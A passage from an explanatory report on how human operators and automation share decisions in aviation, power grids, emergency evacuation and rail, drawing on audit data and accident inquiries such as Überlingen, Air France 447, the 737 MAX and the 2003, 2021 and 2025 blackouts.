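Aviation has much better records of routine work. In a Line Operations Safety Audit, trained observers watch a sample of an airline's normal flights and note the problems that arise and how the crew deals with them. The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) used audit data from 9,155 flights worldwide. US regulators and the aviation industry had set up the working group to study how pilots manage an aircraft's flight path with modern automation.

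| Type of record | Number examined | Share involving an aircraft malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Observed normal flights | 9,155 | 20% |
| Major incidents that were not accidents | 20 | Over 50% |
| Accidents | 26 | 15% |

If the 20% applies to the whole sample, crews dealt with malfunctions on about 1,800 flights. The 26 accident reports include about four cases involving a malfunction and none of the routine successes. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group also treats the major incidents with malfunctions as cases in which the pilots successfully reduced the risk. In many of the incidents where the designers had not anticipated the failure, the crew had no checklist and had to rely on their own knowledge.

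The 20% does not measure how often pilots prevented a crash, because malfunctions vary greatly in seriousness and backup equipment would have dealt with some of them whatever the crew did. The three rows also can't be combined into a success rate, because the group chose the accidents and incidents for their relevance to managing the flight path.

The audits also show how seldom crews change one particular plan. Pilots call an approach unstabilised if, for example, the aircraft is too fast or too high shortly before landing. Airlines generally tell crews to abandon such an approach and go around for another attempt. For every 1,000 unstabilised approaches, the audit percentages imply these outcomes:

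| What the crew did | Approaches | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Landed | 870 | Safe landing within all limits |
| Landed | 100 | Safe landing, but outside some limit, such as landing slightly long |
| Went around | 30 | About 29 exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps |

About 10% of the landings exceeded a limit, compared with 98% of the go-arounds, but this does not show that continuing is safer than following the rule. Crews may go around mainly from the worst approaches, and flying slightly too fast with the flaps out is usually much less serious than running off the runway. The figures help explain why pilots continue. They nearly always land without harm, so they come to believe from experience that continuing is safe, and they get little practice at going around. Kahneman and Klein warned about this kind of misleading feedback.

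The same audits include written accounts of how crews used automation. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group reviewed more than 2,200 of these accounts, from flights on which observers had rated the crew's use of automation as poor or outstanding. During climb and descent, problems with autopilot modes contributed to more than 40% of the poor ratings. Calling out and cross-checking each mode change, as procedures require, did not fully protect crews from confusion. The crews who avoided confusion worked out beforehand what the autopilot would do next and briefed each other in more detail than the rules required, which a count of completed checks would not show.

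Pilots may also follow procedures more carefully when observed, and an observer cannot see a risk that a pilot noticed and silently avoided. An audit cannot show what the aircraft would have done without the crew. Pilots' incident reports describe their reasoning better, but pilots write them from memory and choose which events to report, so the reports cannot show how often something happens.

### Which context could go into the software

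Most of the contextual knowledge in these cases is facts that an operator knows and the software lacks. Mussi and colleagues give one reason for train dispatchers to check an AI's rescheduling plan: the dispatchers may know something relevant that is not in the system. Some of these facts would be easy to add to the software.

| What the operator knows | Could the software have it? | What would still need a person |
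|---|---|---|
| A repair crew is already at the substation | Yes, if crews share their location and current job | Asking whether they can safely stop what they are doing |
| A breaker indicator is unreliable | Partly: software can flag a "closed" breaker that carries no current when it should | Going to look at the breaker |
| The neighbouring control room is slow to respond at shift change | Partly, from records of past requests | Finding out what is happening there today |
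| A roof feels spongy underfoot | Only with a suitable sensor | Feeling it, and knowing what a sound roof feels like |

A missing fact about a crew can change which remedies seem possible. Suppose a line will overload in 60 minutes, and a crew can prevent this by operating a switch by hand, which takes 15 minutes. The operator has five minutes to decide if the nearest crew is 40 minutes away, but 45 if a crew is already on site. Software that assumes the crew is 40 minutes away when it is on site will rule out the manual switch 40 minutes too early, and may recommend disconnecting customers instead.

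This would be a good reason to override the software today, but connecting the crews' locations to the software would be safer than relying on overrides permanently, because the next operator might not know where the crews are. Mussi and colleagues report a similar problem in air traffic control. Supervisors decide when to split or merge sectors partly based on how many controllers are available, but the information they need is scattered across several systems.

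The faulty breaker is different because the control room had the wrong information. The operators had the same information as the software, so they had no better view of the breaker. They became suspicious because the voltage had not changed as expected, and software could make that comparison too. But finding out which reading was wrong required someone at the substation. In the model of overrides, that person provided an independent measurement, which a second operator in the control room could not have provided.

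Knowledge of a neighbour's habits is harder to enter reliably. An operator may remember two slow replies from last winter and forget 20 prompt ones, or may not know that the neighbour has since hired more staff. A record of response times, if someone had kept one, would correct this bias. It could not show that the neighbour is currently dealing with a fire, but a telephone call could.

Operators also have the least time to enter facts during an emergency. A practical compromise is to connect the software to sources that update automatically, such as crew locations and equipment records, and let the operator rule out an option with one click. The software should also show how old its information is. If it shows only a recommendation, the operator has to guess which facts went into it and can't tell, for example, that the crew locations are two hours out of date and need checking.

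### Value judgements inside technical ones

Other decisions depend on whose interests come first, which extra sensors cannot settle. Operators may not notice that they are making such a choice. In a simple house fire that Klein and colleagues describe, the commander sent a crew in through the front with a hose. Spraying water through the back windows might have been faster, but it would have driven the fire further into the house. When the interviewers asked about this option, he said people who should know better used it too often, to reduce the risk to their crews. He thought it could be right if nobody was inside or the house was not worth saving.

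So the direction of the hose reflected a judgement about how much risk firefighters should take to protect occupants and property. The commander did not consider the alternative during the fire because his training and experience had already settled the question. Software trained on his decisions would learn the same balance, even though nobody had written it down.

### Whose power to cut

Grid operators have more of these choices made for them. Greitzer and Podmore cite a 2004 policy from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability rules for the grid. Under the policy, operators should correct dangerous conditions as quickly as possible, regardless of economic cost. If equipment exceeds its emergency limits, the operator has the authority and responsibility to disconnect customers if necessary. The policy settles how to weigh money against reliability,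 but not which customers should lose power.

Utilities usually decide that in advance too, by exempting the local lines, called feeders, that supply hospitals and other essential services. This makes outages longer for everyone else. Suppose a utility has 100 feeders of equal size and must keep 20 switched off for 12 hours, taking turns:

| Exempt feeders | Feeders sharing the outages | Hours without power for each |
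|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.4 |
| 40 | 60 | 4 |
| 80 | 20 | 12 |

In the last row, no rotation is possible, as happened in the Texas load-shedding of 2021. The exemptions also protect people for reasons unrelated to need. A healthy household next to a hospital keeps its power, while someone who depends on an oxygen machine at home may lose it for four hours. If most hospitals and government buildings are in the city centre, the outskirts bear most of the outages. Outages of the same length can also cause different amounts of harm, since a cold, poorly insulated flat becomes dangerous sooner than a well-insulated house with a battery.

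A written priority list has strong advantages in such a case. The people who write it have time to consult doctors and residents, and they can publish it and correct it if some districts suffer repeatedly. Operators can apply it in seconds. They seldom know who lives on a feeder, so their own choices would often be arbitrary. Operators who use their own discretion may also favour people who can phone the control room, such as a mayor who has its number.

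But a list can be out of date when it is used. If the city opened a school as an emergency shelter that afternoon, the school's feeder may not be on the exempt list. A clinic may have lost its backup generator, or a factory on an exempt feeder may have closed. An operator who knows about such changes can improve on the list.

A reasonable rule is to let operators depart from the list because of new facts, but not because they disagree with its priorities. An operator could spare the school because it has become a shelter, but could not decide that factories matter more than homes. Operators should log each exception so that others can later check who benefited. The distinction will not always be clear. In a cold spell worse than the planners imagined, the priorities may be wrong, and a senior official should be available to change them.

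### When to shut lines off to prevent a wildfire

Strong winds can blow a power line down or into a tree and start a fire, so utilities in places such as California sometimes switch lines off beforehand. The outage is sure to cause some harm, but it is meant to prevent a fire that is unlikely and would cause much more.

Suppose a power line supplies 2,000 people in the hills, and leaving it on carries a 1 in 200 chance of a fire that would threaten 50,000 people in the valley. Leaving it on then exposes an average of 250 people to a fire (50,000 ÷ 200), while switching it off leaves 2,000 without power. The shutoff is therefore worthwhile if being in the path of a fire is more than eight times as bad as losing power. Most people would probably say it is, but the 2,000 bear all the harm from the outage while most of the benefit goes to others. That may be a reason to give them batteries or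 compensation, even if the shutoff is right.

Losing power can also endanger the people in the hills by stopping water pumps or cutting off the telephones they would need to receive an evacuation order. A utility will therefore switch off its lines too readily if it considers only the fires they might start, or wait too long if it considers only the hours without power.

A written threshold, such as a wind speed and level of dryness, makes the decision to shut off a power line fast and consistent. It also includes a judgement about how much harm to accept, even if it looks purely technical. Discretion helps when local conditions differ from the forecast. If someone on a ridge reports branches hitting the line while the nearest weather station shows moderate wind, it would be foolish to wait for the threshold before shutting off the line. Operators could also use a local report to keep a line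 on, but that should require stronger evidence, because a mistake could start a major fire.

The design of the network limits operators' choices. If the only switch is upstream of both a dangerous stretch of line and a town, the operator cannot cut power to the line without also cutting power to the town. Planners set that limit when they decided where to install switches, perhaps decades earlier.

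### Who should leave first

Evacuation leaves more of the value judgement to the person in charge. The earlier rule for ordering an evacuation weighed the drawbacks of leaving against the harm it would prevent, but both differ between groups. Suppose staying through a direct hit would do each person ten units of harm. Leaving would do most residents one unit of harm, but frail care-home residents three, because the journey may injure or kill them. On these figures, most residents should leave if the chance of a hit is above 10%, and the frail care-home residents only if it is above 30%.

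The care homes also need more time. If they take 36 hours to empty and everyone else takes 24, the official has to decide about the residents 12 hours earlier, when the forecast is less certain, and they are the people for whom evacuation is most dangerous. At a 20% chance of a hit, the rule would leave them where they are, and 12 hours later it might be too late to move them.

The official could send buses and medical staff to the care homes immediately. This costs little compared with moving the residents, and if it cuts the time needed to evacuate from 36 hours to 24, the official can wait for a better forecast before deciding. Knowing how many residents can walk, or that a road to one home floods early, would help the official decide where to send the buses and staff. A fixed rule to evacuate every care home at the same probability would ignore these differences. But a written plan should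 guarantee transport for people without cars, because an official in a hurry may assume that everyone can drive.

### What planners have already decided

Software's objective can contain earlier value judgements that its users don't see. Suppose a train dispatcher can hold a train with 300 passengers for four minutes so that 30 people from a late train can catch it instead of waiting an hour. Holding it adds 1,200 passenger-minutes of delay and saves 1,800. An optimiser that minimises train delays will send it on time, while one that minimises passenger delays will hold it, provided that the four minutes do not cause further delays. Mussi and colleagues describe a highly automated arrangement in which railway supervisors could change the software's priorities and delay thresholds. That would give supervisors some control over these value judgements, but a dispatcher who only approved the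 software's plans might never see the settings.

| Decision | Mostly settled beforehand | Mostly left to the person on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting power | Which customers are exempt, and how to weigh cost against reliability | When to start, how much to cut and whether new facts justify an exception |
| Wildfire shutoffs | The weather thresholds and the location of switches | How to use reports from the field |
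| Evacuation | Zones, shelters and transport | When to order it, who should leave first and how much uncertainty to accept |
| Delayed trains | Which types of train have priority, and which delays the software counts | Whether to hold a connection or accept a plan |

The operator who disconnects a feeder makes few of the important value choices, even though no power is cut until that person acts. The emergency manager, or the elected official who signs the order, makes many more. Explaining each recommendation better to grid operators would do little for a district that always loses power first. Its residents need a chance to challenge the disconnection list before the next emergency.

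## Aviation accident inquiries: operators as cause and as rescue

Accident investigators mostly study disasters, which researchers who watch routine flights hardly ever see. In aviation, investigators can use cockpit voice recordings, flight data and radar tracks, often timed to the second, to reconstruct what the automation did, what the crew could see and what the crew decided.

### Überlingen: two opposite commands

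On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were flying at about 36,000 feet towards the same point near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which first warns of nearby traffic and then, if a collision seems close, issues a resolution advisory, a command to climb or descend. The two aircraft's systems coordinate so one commands a climb and the other a descent.

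The times below (in UTC) come from the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). The BFU is Germany's accident investigation bureau.

| Time | Automation | People |
|---|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | A conflict alert goes off at the neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe | Karlsruhe tries 11 times to telephone Zurich but cannot get through |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic | The Tupolev crew has already seen the other aircraft |
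| 21:34:49 | | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend | The Tupolev starts to descend, and the Boeing follows about two seconds later |
| 21:35:03 | | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:19 | | The Boeing crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 21:35:32 | | The aircraft collide, killing all 71 people |

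The BFU calculated that the controller had to give the instruction to descend by 21:33:49 to maintain the required separation between the aircraft. He gave it exactly a minute later, at 21:34:49. A descent of 1,000 feet normally takes a minute at that height, and the aircraft lost their required separation at 21:34:56.

Several safeguards could have alerted the controller sooner. A visual conflict alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, but maintenance work had disabled it without his knowledge. The same work had cut off the direct telephone lines. His colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. He was covering two workstations on two radio frequencies, and a fault in the backup telephone system drew his attention to a late Airbus. The BFU still thought one controller could normally have handled three aircraft safely. He had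 thought so too, and did not call his colleague back.

The Tupolev crew had begun descending on the controller's instruction when they received a TCAS command to climb. A copilot with no assigned role on the flight pointed out the command twice. The pilot in command replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. The crew's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS command, but it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. None of them had practised with TCAS in a simulator, because the airline's simulators did not have it. The BFU believes they would have followed the TCAS command if the controller had not spoken first.

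Both aircraft had been flying at the same level, and they collided about 1,100 feet below it. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed well beneath it, and if the Tupolev had climbed, TCAS would have separated them. They collided because the Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS, and both descended. It mattered more that both crews follow the same source than which one they followed, but the controller was the worse choice because he did not know the instructions TCAS had given.

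### How often pilots obey the collision-avoidance system

In October 2002 the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever the controller says, unless doing so would be too dangerous. Pilots must now act on the system's messages immediately, even if they contradict air traffic control, according to *Resolution advisories* (2025) from FOCA, the Swiss aviation regulator.

Pilots often do not follow these commands correctly. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, studied radar recordings from core European airspace for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. A summary, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, gives results for 1,176 commands that lasted more than eight seconds, scored by two methods:

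| Pilot's response | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after 8 seconds | 38% | 55% |
| Correct after 12 seconds | 55% | 54% |
| Opposite direction after 8 seconds | 34% | 1% |
| Opposite direction after 12 seconds | 17% | 1% |

Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed with fixed thresholds, while Method B allows for pilots who have to change that speed a lot. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet per minute when TCAS commands a descent. If the pilot reacts in five seconds, as the rules expect, and then reduces the climb by 500 feet per minute every second, the aircraft will still be climbing at 500 feet per minute eight seconds after the command. A strict method could count that pilot as disobeying. *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)*, from the airlines' trade association IATA, recommends Method B, partly because it corrects for delays in the radar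 data.

The 34% figure probably results mostly from the scoring, but even under the more generous method, almost half of the responses fall short. Eurocontrol did not study why. According to FlightGlobal, it said its study was not well placed to determine whether incorrect responses reduced safety.

Pilots themselves report fewer failures to follow commands, perhaps because they do not count responses that were slow or weak. The *TCAS RA Survey* estimated that pilots do not follow about 11% of commands. Their most common reason, in 45% of cases, was that they had seen the other aircraft or were avoiding it by eye.

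Seeing the other aircraft is a poor reason to ignore a TCAS command. The Tupolev crew saw the Boeing from about 10 nautical miles away, and the navigator said it would pass beneath them, but its tail struck their wing. In January 2025 an army helicopter collided with an airliner near Washington, killing 67 people, after the helicopter's crew had told the controller that they had the traffic in sight. The airliner was too close to the ground for TCAS to command it to climb or descend.

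One remedy is to automate more of the response. Airbus has a function that uses the autopilot or flight director to help crews follow TCAS commands, and another that reduces the number of commands in congested airspace. The case for more automation is strong here, since the pilot has seconds to act and cannot see which command the other crew has received.

### Air France 447: the autopilot hands over

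Air France flight 447 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) recounts that the captain had left the cockpit and two copilots were at the controls. The airspeed readings no longer agreed. The flight control computers rejected the data, disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust, and switched to a mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

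The BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, reports in a presentation of its *Final Report* (2012) that the pilots' control inputs then destabilised the flight path. The pilots did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, and they were late to notice that they were leaving their flight path. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* adds that the aircraft went outside its safe range of flight less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, before the captain had returned. It then stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The pilots never recognised the stall. The aircraft fell into the sea about four and a half minutes after leaving its cruising level, killing all 228 people on board.

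The pilots needed only to hold roughly the same pitch and thrust, which keeps an aircraft in steady cruise flying safely, until the ice cleared and the readings recovered. But neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude or with unreliable airspeed, according to AVweb. Bainbridge warned about this kind of sudden takeover.

The instruments made the crew's task harder. Fault messages appeared one after another, but according to the BEA they did not help the crew to diagnose the blocked probes or find the right procedure. The stall warning sounded, then cut out when the measured airspeed became so low that the computers treated the readings as invalid. Lowering the nose could set the warning off again, even though this was the correct response.

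### The 737 MAX: an assumption about pilots

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than the previous version, and these tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at a steep angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

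MCAS could act on a reading from either of two sensors, so one faulty sensor was enough to activate it. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US accident investigation board, shows how Boeing came to accept this risk:

1. Boeing identified the hazard that MCAS might push the nose down when it should not.
2. Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, act immediately to counter it and follow a memorised procedure.
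3. It had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator, but simulated only the stabiliser's movement, not a faulty sensor.
4. It rated the hazard "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic".
5. That rating determined the safety requirements for the equipment that supported MCAS.

The omission in the third step mattered because, on the real flights, the faulty sensor activated MCAS and also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. So Boeing had tested whether pilots could deal with a moving stabiliser, but not whether they could pick out that problem among several alarms.

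| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the first accident | Countered several movements, noticed the pattern and switched off the electric trim, which moves the stabiliser | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | Countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, the last few only partly | Crashed, killing 189 |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | Countered the first movement partly, switched off the electric trim, and apparently switched it back on about half a minute before the crash | Crashed, killing 157 |

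Before the Ethiopian crew's flight, the FAA had ordered changes to the flight manual telling pilots to switch off the electric trim and leave it off. The crew correctly switched it off, which stopped MCAS, but this was not enough because the aircraft was still badly out of trim and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to stay level.

Such an assumption can greatly change the estimated crash rate. In a hypothetical case where a sensor fault occurs once in a million flights, it causes one crash per billion flights if one crew in 1,000 fails to handle it, but 100 per billion if one crew in ten fails. Two of these three flights crashed. Three flights are too few for a reliable estimate of the crew failure rate, but even a statistically generous estimate is above 9%.

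The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a fault, and that the FAA develop proper methods for testing how pilots respond. It did not object to relying on pilots. The FAA and industry had already reported in a joint 2002 study that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. Mica Endsley, whose experiments measured the out-of-the-loop problem, also told Congress about faults in the cockpit interface and in the process used to design it.

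### Qantas 32: a crew with time

On 4 November 2010, a Qantas Airbus A380 was climbing through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore when one of its four engines broke apart. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, pieces of a turbine disc went through the wing, ripped open a fuel tank and cut large bundles of wiring. Australia's transport accident investigation bureau, the ATSB, reported in *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013) that the crew faced many system failures, completed the required actions and landed safely back in Singapore.

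Time probably helped the crew most. The aircraft could still fly, and they spent about 50 minutes working through the fault messages before preparing to land. Their message display was similar to the one that failed to help the Air France crew. A long list of faults can help people who have most of an hour to read it, but it can be useless or harmful when they have to act within a minute.

The crew was also larger than usual. *Qantas Flight 32* (Sullivan, 2010) lists a captain, a first officer, a second officer, another captain in training as an examiner, and a third captain supervising that training. One pilot could fly while others dealt with the messages, checked the work or went to look at the damage. But extra people help only if they have a role and the person in charge listens to them. The Tupolev also had five people in the cockpit, and the one who was right about TCAS could not persuade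 the others.

The crew handled a new combination of faults by working through messages in order, sharing tasks and checking each other, all of which Airbus crews routinely practise. The ATSB praised them for acting "as a competent team in accordance with standard operating procedures and practices". The inquiry cannot show how much practice contributed compared with the time available or the additional captains, because nobody can repeat the flight with only two pilots or only ten minutes.

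### What differed between the cases

| | Time | Cues | Training | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Überlingen | About 35 seconds after the TCAS command | Clear but contradictory | No simulator practice with TCAS | Unclear: the manual supported both commands |
| Air France 447 | Less than a minute to prevent the loss of control | Missing airspeed, many messages, an intermittent stall warning | No manual flying at high altitude | Two copilots, with the captain out of the cockpit |
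| Lion Air 610 | Several minutes, interrupted every few seconds | Several alarms from one hidden cause | A general procedure, but no tests of it with these alarms | The pilots could override MCAS, but it kept acting |
| Qantas 32 | About 50 minutes for the messages | Very many messages, but usable | Well-practised routines | One captain in command of a team |

Time alone does not explain the outcomes. The Lion Air 610 crew had several minutes, but they had to counter MCAS repeatedly, which left little attention for finding the cause. The previous crew had handled the same fault in the same aircraft. That crew may have been more skilful, luckier or quicker to notice the pattern, but the flight data do not show which.

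Clear authority is easier to provide than extra time, because a rule can state beforehand which command takes priority. Following the rule still has to become a habit, as the figures on TCAS compliance show. Better cues take more work, because designers have to test whole failures with all their alarms and write messages that point to the cause or the most urgent action.

### Hindsight and selection

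Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once we know it. Readers of the Überlingen timeline can see both commands side by side, which nobody could do that night. The controller did not know that TCAS had told the Tupolev to climb. The Tupolev crew did not know that the Boeing was descending, but they did know that the controller had mentioned the conflicting traffic and repeated his instruction. If the crew had made the same decisions and the aircraft had missed each other by 100 feet, most people would probably judge them less harshly.

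Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by listing, for each decision, only what the crew could have known at the time. They can also show other pilots the same information without revealing the outcome and ask what they would do. If most of them make the same choice, blaming the crew does little to explain the accident.

Inquiries start from bad outcomes, so even a careful reading of a single report cannot remove selection bias. The safe Lion Air flight became famous only because the same aircraft crashed on its next flight. If maintenance staff had fixed the sensor overnight, few people outside the airline would have heard that a crew had rescued an aircraft from MCAS. The radar study of TCAS avoids this bias because it counted commands regardless of how the encounter ended.

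Investigators also choose which people to examine. *Final Report*, a later re-analysis of the Überlingen collision, says the BFU concentrated on how crews should respond to conflicting commands. The re-analysis therefore widened the scope to include what had influenced the controller.

### When "human error" names a design fault

The BFU named two immediate causes at Überlingen, both human mistakes: the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS command. But it also named contradictory rules and the staffing of the night shift as causes, and these conditions would have remained for the next controller and crew. Most of its recommendations concerned rules, training, staffing and equipment.

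The label "human error" is most misleading when many competent people make the same mistake with the same equipment. Nearly all the pilots in Casner and colleagues' simulator study also followed false airspeed readings, so the Air France crew's confusion was not unusual. On the 737 MAX, none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* reports that NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described a gap between those assumptions and crews' experience, and stressed that the agency's report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions.

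Not every error is a design fault. The first Lion Air crew's success shows that pilots' actions still mattered, and the Air France pilots made control inputs that they did not have to make. But a crew error and a design fault can both contribute to the same crash. A manufacturer that relies on pilots to correct its software is assuming that they will succeed often enough, and it should have to test that assumption as it would test a sensor or an engine.

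## Inquiries into blackouts, stalled vehicles and a false public alert

Records of failures on the ground are patchier than those of air accidents. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout new expert panel report*, investigators of the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal had significant difficulty getting good data from several Spanish companies. The main account of why driverless taxis stalled in San Francisco came from the company that runs them. Like the air inquiries, these records are open to hindsight bias and are better evidence of how operators fail than of how often they do.

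### North America, 2003: the alarms that stopped

On 14 August 2003, a blackout spread from Ohio across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force estimated in its *Interim Report* (2003) that the blackout affected an area with 50 million people. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days.

The blackout began in the territory of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. Its control-room software checked incoming measurements and sounded an alarm when equipment failed or exceeded a limit. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm program stalled while processing an event and produced no more alarms, though the rest of the system kept collecting correct measurements. FirstEnergy had no separate alarm to warn that the program had failed, so the operators took the silence to mean that nothing was wrong.

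| Time | On the grid | In the control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | | FirstEnergy's alarms stop |
| 14:32 | A main line has briefly disconnected | A neighbouring utility telephones to ask about it, but FirstEnergy's operators have seen nothing |
| 14:54 | | The backup server fails too; computer staff get an automatic page but do not tell the operators |
| 15:05 | A main line touches a tree and disconnects | FirstEnergy's operators do not notice |
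| 15:08 | | Computer staff restart the server and believe they have fixed it, but the alarms are still frozen |
| 15:32 | A second main line disconnects | |
| 15:41 | A third disconnects, and smaller lines start to fail | |
| 15:42 | | An operator tells the computer staff that nothing seems to be updating |
| 15:45 | | The shift supervisor tells his manager that they seem to be losing the system |
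| 16:06 | A fourth main line disconnects, and the cascade begins | FirstEnergy has not disconnected any customers |

The stalled program moved to the backup server in the same state and brought it down 13 minutes later. The regional coordinator, MISO, should have been a second line of defence, but its model of the grid was effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04. An analyst had switched off the model's automatic runs to fix a data problem, forgot to switch them back on and went to lunch. Colleagues later noticed and turned them back on, but the model failed again because it still counted a disconnected line as working.

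FirstEnergy's operators had other clues. Some chart recorders were drawing flat lines, and screens that normally refreshed in one to three seconds at times took up to 59. Neighbouring companies and a nuclear plant telephoned about disturbances. When the neighbouring utility rang again at 15:19, a FirstEnergy operator replied that without an alarm he saw no problem. In the terms of the model of overrides, the callers had an independent measurement, but the operators judged their reports by the alarm system, which was silent. This was an error of omission, like those in Skitka's experiment.

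The operators' working conditions made the error more likely. The person responsible for voltage sat across the hall from the people responsible for the lines, and they kept separate handwritten logs. They had no wall map of the grid, and none had trained for emergencies on a simulator. They had software for testing what would happen if another line failed, and it was probably running, but nobody consulted it that afternoon.

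Investigators calculated that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed could have prevented the wider blackout. FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers remotely and would have had to send staff to disconnect the rest. If that had taken 20 minutes, the operators would have had to decide by 15:46, one minute after the supervisor raised the alarm with his manager, and the investigators thought it might already have been too late by then. If the operators had noticed the first line failure at 15:05, they would have had about 40 minutes to decide.

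### Texas, 2021: cutting power to save the grid

During a severe freeze in February 2021, operators in Texas could see clearly that they were short of power. North American grids run at a frequency of 60 hertz, which falls when customers use more power than generators supply. So many power stations failed that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had to disconnect customers to bring demand down to supply.

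Community Impact's *ERCOT Texas power system was less than 5 minutes from collapse* (2021) gives the sequence for the early hours of 15 February, as described by ERCOT's chief executive, Bill Magness:

| Time | Frequency | ERCOT's order |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sharpest fall | Falling | Disconnect 2,000 megawatts |
| Minutes before 1:55 a.m. | Below 59.4 hertz | Disconnect another 3,000 |
| 1:55 a.m. | Has reached a low of 59.302 hertz | Disconnect another 3,500 |
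| 1:57 a.m. | About 59.7 hertz | |
| 2:00 a.m. | Rises to 60.1 hertz | Disconnect a final 2,000 |

Magness said that a statewide blackout had been about four minutes and 37 seconds away, which was the time left before power stations in Texas could start disconnecting to protect themselves. They could do so once the frequency had stayed below 59.4 hertz for nine minutes, and each disconnection would have pushed the frequency lower.

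Texas also had equipment that disconnects customers automatically, but only once the frequency falls to 59.3 hertz. The frequency stopped falling just above that level. If it had stayed there, the nine minutes could have run out before the equipment acted, so the operators' orders covered a gap in the automation.

The whole grid might not have collapsed without those orders, because a further fall in frequency would have triggered the automatic cuts. But waiting to find out would have been reckless. Staff of the US federal energy regulator, FERC, write in *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) that operators disconnected customers "to avoid entire system blackouts". After a complete blackout, operators would have had to restart the grid from the few power stations that can start without outside power.

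The cuts still did great harm. They reached 20,000 megawatts and lasted 70.5 hours (Coleman, *2021 Cold Weather*). More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for four days (American City & County, *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures, recommendations to prevent Winter Storm Uri*). The operators could not have avoided most of this, because an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation, nearly half of the state's record winter demand, was out of service for more than two days (FERC, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas and the South Central*, 2021).

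Better information could have made the cuts less damaging. MMUA's *Final Report Released on February Electric Grid Outages* describes how some of the cuts hit facilities that produced and processed natural gas for power stations. Many of these facilities were not on the list of critical customers, and investigators could not establish how much the cuts had reduced the gas supply. Suppose that for every 1,000 megawatts an operator disconnects, power stations lose the fuel to generate 200. The operator then has to disconnect 1,250 megawatts to reduce the shortfall by 1,000. Planners could have corrected the list in the summer, but nobody could have done so in the few minutes before 2 a.m.

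The Texas operators didn't need to rely on intuition as much as FirstEnergy's did, because they had one number to watch, one remedy that worked within minutes and clear authority to use it.

### Iberia, 2025: 21 seconds and the hours before

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe for over 20 years (*28 April 2025 Blackout*, 2026). The association set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate, led by two from companies the blackout had not affected. The panel published its final report in March 2026.

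The cause was high voltage. Grid operators control voltage partly through reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that sustains it. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, and many generators do this while they run. When high voltage makes one of them disconnect, the voltage can rise further and make another disconnect.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the slides for the panel's media briefing, gives the times of the cascade:

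| Time | Event | Generation lost so far in these events |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators disconnect in Granada | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | More disconnect in Badajoz | 1,082 MW |
| 12:33:17 | More disconnect in five provinces | 2,010 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and the peninsula loses step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect | |

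Klaus Kaschnitz, who helped lead the panel, put the "point of no return" at 12:33:18, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring, coordination*. That was 21 seconds after the first loss, and for 19 of those seconds operators had evidence of only one event. No operator could have diagnosed the problem, chosen a remedy and carried it out in that time.

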